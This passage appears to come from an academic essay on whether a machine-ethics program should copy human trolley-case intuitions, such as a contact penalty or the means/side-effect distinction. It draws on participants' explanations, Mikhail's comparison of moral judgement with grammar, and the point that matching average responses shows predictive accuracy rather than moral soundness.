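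A program that aimed only to match people's ratings would need a penalty for touching the victim. But in 13% of the explanations about contact, people denied that it made a moral difference, though they had rated harm involving contact as worse. One participant called their earlier view "hard to justify now". People also denied the moral difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect in 17% of the explanations about it, and they were worse at explaining that difference than the one about contact. It seems reasonable to leave the contact penalty out, but anyone who does so and keeps the means condition needs a reason other than agreement with human judgement.

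Mikhail's comparison with language can be used to defend moral judgements that people can't justify. People speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar, so a judgement they can't explain isn't necessarily arbitrary and may rest on a good principle. But a sentence is grammatical in English largely because English speakers accept it, and few people think that an act is permissible just because most people accept it. Judgements that vary little across ages and religions could reflect a sound principle or a bias that everyone shares.

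Human judgements can still be evidence about morality, and most philosophers who use trolley cases treat them that way. They are stronger evidence when people keep them after reflection, and when the feature that produces them still seems relevant once someone points it out. A match with people's average first response doesn't show that either condition holds, but it does show that the program predicts what people will say. This is useful to psychologists, and to engineers who don't want a robot's decisions to surprise the people around it.
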